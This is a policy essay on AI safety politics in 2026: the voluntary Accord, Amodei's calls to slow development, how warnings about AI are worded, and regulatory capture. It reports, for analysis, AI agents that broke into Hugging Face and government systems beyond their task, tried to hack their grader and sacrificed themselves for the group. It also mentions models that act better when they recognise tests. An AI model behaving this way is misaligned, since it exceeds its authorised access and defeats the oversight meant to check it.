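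Suppose a company tests its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and then AI makes its research ten times faster. Between tests, the models would improve as much as they used to in two and a half years. An auditor checking whether the controls are "operating as intended" would find that every test took place on schedule and could report no fault. If the Accord required testing to keep pace with research, the auditor would have grounds to object. The companies could still fix this at one of their regular meetings, but the reported wording doesn't oblige them to.

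The controls look more useful for ordinary failures of oversight. Under the Accord, a second team would have to make sure someone dealt with an alert like the one OpenAI's staff set aside before the Hugging Face break-in, and a board committee would oversee that team. The committee may matter more than the team, because an extra internal team doesn't help much if executives can ignore it. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first of the hacks.

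No law requires the companies to keep these promises. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would watch over it. He also planned to name someone to oversee it. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to.

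Outside experts disagreed about how much this would achieve. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California (not the Arvind Narayanan who wrote about AI as a normal technology), thought the Accord balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust and expected incidents like the recent hacks to have worse consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers, because the American people suffer the consequences of unsafe decisions. Jia's point is premise 3 of the case for danger, and Pascal's are premises 4 and 5, so news readers could find much of the missing argument in coverage of the Accord.

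Trump drew the opposite conclusion from competition. Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". He described a race with China that would have a winner, a loser and no second place. The week before, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump did not want to cooperate much further "because we're leading", and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?"

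That question makes sense if the only danger is losing. A country that is ahead gives up part of its lead by agreeing to slow down, so it needs something in return. If premises 2 and 3 are true, the leader might lose control of its own AI, so it has a reason to want more time, provided its rival slows down too. People who want an international agreement therefore have to persuade the leading country that winning could go badly, not just that racing is dangerous.

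### Warnings without reasons

People can hear an accurate warning and still learn very little from it. At the White House, Amodei told reporters that "the technology has very real risks" and that the mechanism for handling them was still under discussion. Someone who saw only that remark on the news would not learn what the risks were, or that Amodei had published a long argument about them two weeks earlier.

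Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public also warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu cites. The same document sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A prospectus must disclose risks to the business, so even a very serious warning in one isn't a proposal for how society should respond.

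Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a fuller account on CNBC on the day of the signing, one day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. He said the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model at all. The aim was to make "very confident safety cases" so that people "don't have a bunch of anxiety". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Reducing anxiety is a poor goal unless the safety case is sound, because people who face a real danger need to know about it.

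### When the head of an AI company makes the argument

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared in mid-September, shortly after a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a dire public warning about AI. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that within days Altman and Musk had also called for slower development. Amodei accepts that going slower has a downside. He begins the essay with the benefits he expects from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

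The first of two developments that had changed Amodei's mind about the pace was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei writes that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". The argument requires only that AI improve faster than the methods for controlling it, not that there be a strict intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating by itself. Estimates suggesting that self-sustaining acceleration had not yet begun therefore don't refute it.

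The second was the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei fears more capable agents could repeat on a catastrophic scale. His account stresses how the agents cooperated. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system grading them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He answers the objection that this was one company's mistake by saying that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The disclosures from Anthropic and Meta support that reply by showing that several companies had trouble keeping models inside their tests, but they don't show that agents at other companies had cooperated in the same way.

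Amodei asks for something less drastic than a pause. Companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Researchers could use that time to study how models deceive, cheat and hack, which today's models can already do. Amodei compares doing alignment research on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

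The plan has three steps, which can overlap:

| Step | Who acts | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company, then governments | Give outside assessors employee-like access; governments would require this of every leading company |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries, with government support where the law gets in the way | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress |
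| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Cooperate as far as possible, and find ways to verify that everyone complies |

The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Requiring companies to admit them would be a real public rule, so the essay proposes policy as well as describing the danger. But the plan would give outsiders a good view of AI development without control over it. The evaluators' listed duties do not include stopping a training run, and in the plan's summary, the companies themselves would agree on the limits to progress.

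Amodei writes that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. More time would make democratic decisions easier to reach, but it wouldn't settle who makes them if the companies fail to agree. Supporters of Team Human, a campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, instead demand that governments reach an international agreement to slow down AI.

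In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, and thinks regulation can change which uses of a technology make money. But Amodei's company was winning that race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf's objection doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere, because someone who is honestly worried about a danger can still be the wrong person to decide how much of it others should accept.

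The objection also doesn't refute the case that AI is dangerous. If AI could advance beyond human control, that is true no matter who says it, and Karpf's worry about a handful of companies racing without restraint gives governments another reason to intervene. Karpf and Amodei disagree about how much the companies should be trusted to set the pace of AI development.

Huamani and Chan note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump stood in the way. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they arrive on time and how long they have gone without a crash. However, a public authority, not the airline, decides whether a plane is fit to fly. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace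 the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moved closer to that kind of authority by proposing principles for AI legislation.

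## Explanations for why the case is left out

People leave out all or part of the case for danger for different reasons. Six explanations are common. Although they compete, several can be true at once because they mostly concern different groups.

| Explanation | Whose omissions it would explain | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| They reject a premise | Sceptical researchers and officials | They say which premise is wrong, and new evidence can change their minds |
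| They soften the message to stay credible | Safety advocates | They are blunter in private, and ask for more once events support them |
| They put growth and the race with China first | Governments | They resist safety rules even when they accept that AI is risky |
| They avoid alarming customers and investors | AI companies | They go quieter as more money is at stake |
| They leave recommendations to others | Forecasters | They discuss policy in separate works, or not at all |
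| They think the argument serves industry | Officials | Warnings from companies persuade them less than events do |

### Disbelief

Narayanan and Kapoor fit the first explanation well. They explained in 2025 why they expected AI to change the world slowly, and they revised part of that view as AI improved.

President Trump fits this explanation less well. On 13 September 2026 he said unnamed negative forces were hyping dangers that would never happen, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), which cites the *Washington Post*. He did not say which step of the argument was wrong. He also told reporters that day that he would not downplay concerns about AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

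Many people believe the warnings but still don't treat them as important, so disbelief can't be what stops them from making AI a political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. About nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters, didn't rank AI that high.

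### The dispute over candour

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why safety advocates had asked for so little. They strongly suspected that AI would reshape politics as much as nuclear weapons had. But to people who looked only at AI's abilities at the time, it seemed more like the latest app or cryptocurrency, and few policymakers wanted to act. Many advocates, including Anthropic, therefore asked for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws, chip export controls, and data on AI's effects on jobs. Amodei now thinks these were not enough, but writes that they "felt like all that was possible".

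Amodei also gives a reason unrelated to political feasibility. He says that in 2023 and 2024 it wasn't clear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Transparency would provide the evidence for a better law later. By June 2026 he thought the time for that law had come, and he proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. The most capable models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release.

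Only the first of these reasons, that nobody would listen if advocates asked for more, amounts to softening the message. Advocates who ask for less because nobody yet knows what to require are describing the problem accurately.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour attacked the first kind of reasoning in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people in AI safety who privately thought all progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) should stop, but publicly supported milder plans. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably leads listeners to believe something false.

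Leahy and Alfour's best argument is that when many researchers moderate their message to stay credible, each makes it harder for the others to say what they think. Many safety researchers had publicly backed responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. When Leahy and Alfour called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

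One reader objected that this isn't what people normally mean by lying. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide that they prefer $20. Alfour was unimpressed by readers who replied that lies of omission are not lies, and wrote a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*. Still, the minimum-wage example shows that backing a second-best policy becomes misleading when you let people think it is your first choice.

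Amodei may have done nothing wrong by that test. Leahy and Alfour complain that he used responsible scaling to make a moratorium look extreme, but he has since said that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. If he already thought so at the time, he was openly disagreeing with them rather than hiding that he agreed.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thinks that mild requests also fail as tactics. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he discusses SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. Soares had advised the drafters to say openly that AI could cause human extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. A friend who helped write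 the bill concluded from the veto instead that an even milder bill might have become law.

Soares cites opponents of regulation such as JD Vance, now the vice president, who had argued that rules would "entrench the tech incumbents". Soares thinks politicians took the bill for an attempt to protect established companies because its requests were so mild. It looked "fishy" to them because people who really thought everyone might die would ask for more than annual reports. But he concedes that he and his friend could each interpret the veto to fit what they already believed.

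Soares's other evidence comes from private conversations. At one dinner, he encouraged the guests to speak frankly to an elected official, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that recursive self-improvement and superintelligence could kill everyone, and that this might start within three years. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky also asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

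These are anecdotes from a man promoting a book, but they match the softening explanation's prediction that people would be blunter in private. Some members of Congress had praised the book to its authors, though at the time of writing none would endorse it publicly.

### What the message tests measured

Advocates who soften the message have some experimental support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (October 2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

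Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological reasons, and one of them applies directly to an intelligence explosion. People underestimate exponential growth, even when they know they tend to, so a story in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about everyday harms to create public demand for rules, which could then cover catastrophic risks too.

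Something has to rank last, so the result doesn't show that the messages about existential risk had no effect. But campaigners noticed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and other unlikely allies endorsed a declaration whose priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", both of which a voter can support without believing that AI could kill anyone.

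Blunt messages also have some support. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion that Soares gave at Harvard. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose from 50% to 70%. The rise in the median overstates the change because the answers came in bands up to 20 points wide. The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

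Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, the study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal rules. They may have exaggerated how much their views had changed, since they were asked straight afterwards, and the effect may fade.

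These results are compatible, because Wilson and Kestin and Soares mainly measured what people thought, while Trippenbach and colleagues studied what would make people act. Jain's poll shows that someone can expect extinction and still care more about other things. Plain speech seems to change some minds, but messages about jobs and children seem better at getting people to act.

That may depend on whether the danger still sounds hypothetical. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which people turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The full story of the Hugging Face incident came out between the two rounds, so the second script told that story instead.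 Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no percentages. The incident may not explain all of that effect, because the second script also differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction.

People in the first round also backed all six proposed policies, including incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This complicates the argument for plain speech, because a campaigner who wants one particular rule may not need to make the case for danger at all. But if the rule has to be strong enough for an intelligence explosion, the campaigner still has to explain what it is for.

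### From Bletchley to "super intelligence"

Governments spoke more openly about catastrophe in 2023 than they did for most of the next three years.

| Date | Event | Official wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Innovation and inclusivity join safety as goals |
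| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the US and UK decline to sign |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US renames its AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | "People, planet and progress" |
| By November 2026 | The US renames its centre again | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

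A change of name doesn't always mean a change of work. The British institute dropped the word "safety" from its name but went on studying loss of control, as its 2026 work on monitoring shows. The American centre's latest name simply follows Trump's order to call all AI "super intelligence". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre keeps more from the public by not publishing its research than by changing its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November it had stopped publishing and had no permanent leader.

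At the Paris summit, Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Abiri (2025) quotes the speech in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as an example of the Regulation Sacrifice, his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. AI companies used similar language. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" in a March 2025 submission to the American government. In a June 2026 fact sheet, the White House called the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

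Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead in AI would last, safety rules would slow a country down considerably, and the extra speed would help national security more than the lost oversight would hurt it. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

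An intelligence explosion could weaken that reply, because faster research can turn a small lead into a large one. But it would also make the third assumption harder to defend unless control kept pace, and according to premise 2 of the case for danger, it would not.

The clearest evidence that the race affects policy is that Trump called off an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that he was due to sign on 21 May 2026. He said the US was leading China and he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, adds that David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

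The signed order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models.

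Officials can also hear the case for danger and still put the race with China first. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and people may lose control of it. Soon after Vance read it, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. According to Soares, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Vance did not dispute that AI might get out of control. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) describes how slowing down becomes the dangerous option once American primacy in technology counts as a matter of national security.

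People who fear China can still support rules on AI. Some conservative men in Engagious's focus groups worried that China would not restrain itself if the US did, but most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

### What companies leave unsaid

Leahy and Alfour wrote in 2023 that many leaders of AI companies would say privately that progress should stop, but not publicly, because saying so would hurt them in the race. If companies stay quiet to protect their business, they are likely to become quieter as more money is at stake.

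In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave some of its strongest warnings while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. By December the journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen were writing that the most powerful AI companies were once again "begging to be slowed down or stopped" (quoted in Political Wire, *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations*, 2026).

A narrower version of the explanation still holds. A company can warn about the whole industry without losing customers to a rival, since the warning applies to the rival too. Admitting its own recklessness would hurt it much more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly". Coxon added that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Companies have given similar warnings about the danger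 of AI themselves, but it took a departing employee to say that they were acting irresponsibly.

### Forecasts that stop at describing

Some authors leave out recommendations because they are writing a forecast. Dean Ball, a policy writer, published his essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) in two parts. The first, from 5 February, is about the automation of AI research. The second followed a week later with the subtitle "What is the policymaker to do?" Someone who read only the first part could wrongly conclude that Ball had nothing to say about policy.

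Dividing the work like this lets readers accept a forecast without feeling that they are endorsing a political programme, but the recommendations may reach fewer people. On Ball's site, the first part has 167 likes and the second has 60, though likes are a crude measure of readership.

*AI 2027* also aimed to predict accurately and did not recommend a policy. It still led to the vice president being asked about pausing AI, so a forecast can start a policy debate without taking a side in it. This explanation is the most innocent of the six. It can explain why a forecast recommends nothing, but not why one would describe an explosion without mentioning that it might be dangerous.

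### Suspicion of the messenger

On 14 September 2026, Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he didn't name any companies or explain what they hoped to gain. Political Wire later suggested that they might want regulation to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

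If suspicion of the companies is the obstacle, the same warning should be more persuasive from another source. This happened in Engagious's focus groups, where the chief executives' warnings did not persuade the conservatives but the Hugging Face story did.

Soares's theory that politicians were suspicious because advocates asked for so little doesn't explain Vance's reaction as well. By September, Amodei had asked for powers to block the release of models and for the whole industry to slow down, and Vance was still suspicious. Bolder requests may work better when they come from people who don't run AI companies.

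It is hard to tell how much the suspicion matters to Vance, because he also cited competition with China in the same remarks. Two weeks later, when the White House announced the Accord, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). He seems to distrust regulation more than he distrusts the companies, since someone who thought the companies were trying to deceive the government would not normally trust them to check themselves. He might well prefer voluntary promises if he only feared that new laws would keep out smaller firms.

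### Autumn 2026 as a test

Several things happened within about three weeks in September 2026. Coxon resigned. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. Robles's outlet, Nextgov, reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. ABC News reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called on 13 September for "decisive action now" to slow AI down. The next day Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He signed the Accord on 29 September.

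The change among company leaders fits the softening explanation, since they asked for more once events had made their warnings credible. It also fits Amodei's own, simpler explanation that the danger had grown. Both explanations predict the same timing, so only private statements from before September could distinguish them. Leahy and Alfour's report from 2023 and Coxon's from 2026 suggest that some people in the industry had long been more worried than they let on.

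Jeffries cited the chief executives in support of slowing down, so not every official discounts a warning because it comes from industry. He also faced an election in November. According to 凤凰网, the *Washington Post* reported that Democrats were attacking the administration for resisting regulation. Politicians may ignore an argument for years without rejecting it, then take it up when it could win them votes, a possibility that none of the six explanations covers.

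Trump's position changed least. On 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI must accelerate without government ground rules. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, did not share. If Trump's only worry had been that China would refuse to slow down, signs of Chinese interest in rules should have made him more open to an agreement. He may have distrusted Xi, but the reason he gave for not cooperating further was that the US was ahead.

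Trump signed the Accord four days after Gold's article. Its checks were voluntary and didn't require anyone to slow down, so a president who prioritized winning the race could have signed it whether or not he believed the warnings.

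## Regulatory capture and how it works in AI policy

Vance never explained what he thought AI companies hoped to gain from regulation. The usual suspicion is regulatory capture, in which industry influence makes a policy serve private interests against the public interest. Opponents of regulation tend to use the term for strict rules that keep small firms out of a market, while critics of the big companies more often use it for rules that lobbyists have weakened. The two accusations need different evidence, and showing that a company had something to gain isn't enough to prove either.

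### From Stigler's theory to a stricter test

The idea of regulatory capture goes back to *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He rejected the belief that governments regulate only to correct market failures, and treated regulation as a product that companies acquire from government, often to keep competitors out. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit.

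The economics site ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took part of the argument from Mancur Olson, who studied why some groups organise better than others. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $1 a year and earns five companies $20 million each. Few consumers will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, and most will never hear of the rule. Each company, though, would pay a lobbyist $1 million to keep the rule. The companies win even though consumers lose as much as the companies gain.

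"As a rule" is too strong. A later retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses and uses that sentence as the main example. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the business historian David Moss also think the old view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators is too simple. In the conclusion to their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, they write that the more extreme diagnoses "no longer have compelling evidence behind them".

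The same book, by Carpenter and Moss (2013), sets a stricter test. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they complain that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to show what caused what. Under their definition, capture has four parts:

- Regulation moves away from the public interest.
- It moves towards the interests of the regulated industry.
- This happens consistently or repeatedly.
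- It happens because the industry intended it and acted to bring it about.

The public interest is the hardest part to establish. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket finding it in laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency would then be captured to the extent that special interests had pulled its policy away from the purpose of those laws. Carpenter also thinks capture ranges from weak to strong.

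That yardstick works for an agency that enforces an established law, but less well for AI, where much of the argument is about what the first laws should contain. If companies shape the law, an agency could follow it faithfully and still serve the industry. The yardstick can't be applied to the White House Accord, because the Accord isn't based on a statute.

Judgements about capture also depend on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a licensing law leaves only three companies able to build the most capable models. If those models are harmless, the public gets higher prices and less choice with no benefit. If they are as dangerous as some fear, the law might prevent a catastrophe, though it would also concentrate power in three companies. Two people could therefore agree on who lobbied for the law and still disagree about whether it was capture. A critic can't use the charge of capture to show that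 AI is safe, because anyone making that charge already assumes that the law does more harm than good.

### What doesn't count as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a simpler test in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, where a policy counts as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The table applies these criteria to a government considering a sensible rule that would require outside experts to test every advanced AI model before its release.

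| What happens | Did the company change the rule? | Is the public worse off? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company spends $10 million lobbying against the rule and loses | No | No | Lobbying |
| Its engineers show that models can recognise the planned tests and behave better during them, so the government designs better tests | Yes | No | Shared expertise |
| The government adopts the rule unprompted, and the company gains because it already uses outside testers and its rivals don't | No | No | A rule that happens to suit the company |
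| The company persuades officials to accept its own tests instead, and a dangerous model gets through | Yes | Yes | Capture |

Real cases are harder to judge because nobody can see what the government would have done without the company's influence. Officials may have planned to drop the outside tests anyway, to save money.

The two definitions can also give different answers. Carpenter and Moss require a repeated pattern, so one bad decision about testing might not qualify, and they also require intent. Wei and colleagues include "cultural capture", in which officials adopt an industry's views because they admire its executives or share a background with them. An official who agrees with a chief executive because the executive seems glamorous may produce a bad policy without anyone intending it.

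Governments can misuse regulation too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns about what it calls the inverse of capture, in which the regulator is the threat. An agency with great power over AI labs could use safety reports to spy on what their models can do, demand backdoors into their systems, or punish labs that are out of political favour. Making the agency independent of industry would not prevent this.

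### Keeping rivals out or weakening the rules

Entry-barrier capture produces rules that burden rivals more than incumbents. Corrosive capture weakens, delays or blocks rules. The term "corrosive capture" comes from Carpenter's chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines.

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that AI safety rules are especially prone to entry-barrier capture. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which campaigners who sincerely want a rule for moral reasons help companies that would profit from it. R Street doesn't accuse AI safety advocates of dishonesty, but it is suspicious of the companies, which face fierce competition. Five or six of them have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind, and R Street reports that quality-adjusted prices have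 fallen by about 80% since 2023. A company under that much pressure might well want the government to hold back its rivals.

R Street gives a good account of why incumbents might seek capture, but it concludes only that capture "may be a rational strategy" for them, and it doesn't trace any particular rule from a company's request to a harmful result. It also mentions that companies may get involved early because they expect harsher rules if they stay out. A company with that motive would try to soften the rules, which could lead to corrosive capture and also benefit its rivals.

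Wei and colleagues list several forms of corrosive capture: rules too weak to protect the public, exceptions for favoured companies, agencies without enough money to enforce the law, and weak federal policies that displace stronger state ones. They note that most AI policy commentators who discuss regulatory capture mean Stigler's version, in which incumbents support strict rules. Among the experts they interviewed, however, a majority feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

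People can therefore easily support one accusation with evidence for the other. Suppose someone argues that safety rules are a scheme to keep out start-ups, and cites the millions that large AI companies spend on lobbying. If the companies spent that money opposing safety rules, their lobbying is evidence of attempted corrosive capture and counts against the accusation.

It doesn't settle the matter, though, because a company can do both at once. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They could then avoid spending more on compliance, while competitors had to catch up. Such a law might still be good if the large companies' existing practices made AI safe, but otherwise the public would get less competition and no extra safety.

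### What a fixed cost does to small and large firms

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year for audits, reports and specialist staff. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $50 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The large firm might welcome the law despite the cost, because it would hurt smaller competitors more.

Now suppose the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million. The small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays $5 million, so the law slightly favours the small firm.

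| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% of revenue | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A firm that grows past the threshold has a harder time. Suppose it keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs. With revenue of $499 million, it makes $49.9 million. Another $1 million of revenue means it has to comply, which costs $5 million and cuts its profit to $45 million. To make $49.9 million again, it needs revenue of $549 million. At 3% growth a year, that would take about three years, so the owners might prefer to stay below the threshold. At 30% it would take about four months, so a fast-growing AI company would probably not change its plans.

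The owners could also sell to the $50 billion firm. If that firm's existing auditors and staff could cover both businesses, the extra compliance cost would be close to zero, and the growing business would be worth up to $5 million a year more to the buyer than to the founders. An exemption meant to protect small firms could therefore make it easier for a large firm to buy them as they grow. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends requirements that increase with a model's capabilities, which could avoid one large jump in cost.

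A large developer has more models to test, so it may pay more than a small one, but the law would still take a larger share of the small firm's revenue. If the law cost $5 million per model and the large firm released 20 models a year, it would pay $100 million, or 0.2% of its revenue. The small firm would pay 10% of its revenue for a single model.

An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed raised a better objection, that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training one model costs billions of dollars. For a newcomer that has to spend $1 billion on training, a $5 million compliance bill adds only half a percent. Costs of this size can hurt small developers that build cheaper models, but they do little to stop anyone from trying to build the most capable ones. A long approval process might do much more, because a new company could run out of money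 while it waited.

A heavy burden on small firms isn't proof of capture, since someone could regret that burden and still support the rule for its benefits. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory. He points out that rules can improve health or safety overall and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the FDA's requirement to prove that new medicines are safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

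*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* likewise says that heavy compliance costs can unintentionally entrench large labs. That alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires the industry to have intended the result. But if incumbents later discovered that the burden was protecting them and lobbied against an exemption for small firms, they would be attempting capture.

### Metcalf's warning about safety rules

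Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society* in August 2025, argues for caution about safety regulation in particular. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, and complains that few people have examined this danger in AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, captured safety rules could shield the leading companies from competition and unfairly hinder smaller developers, at the public's expense.

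Regulatory capture in AI would be unfair as well as inefficient. A small developer could lose the chance to compete for reasons unrelated to the safety of its models. Customers would have less choice and might pay more. If the rules also failed to make AI safer, the public would bear these harms without getting the protection the rules were meant to provide.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article that cites Metcalf, gives three reasons why AI regulation is so easy to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. Each makes officials more dependent on the industry. Officials need current information to write sensible rules, and the companies that build the models have most of it. A small number of companies can also organise more easily, as Olson's argument predicts.

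An intelligence explosion would make regulatory capture worse, because officials would have less time to study each model and would depend more on what the company that built it told them.

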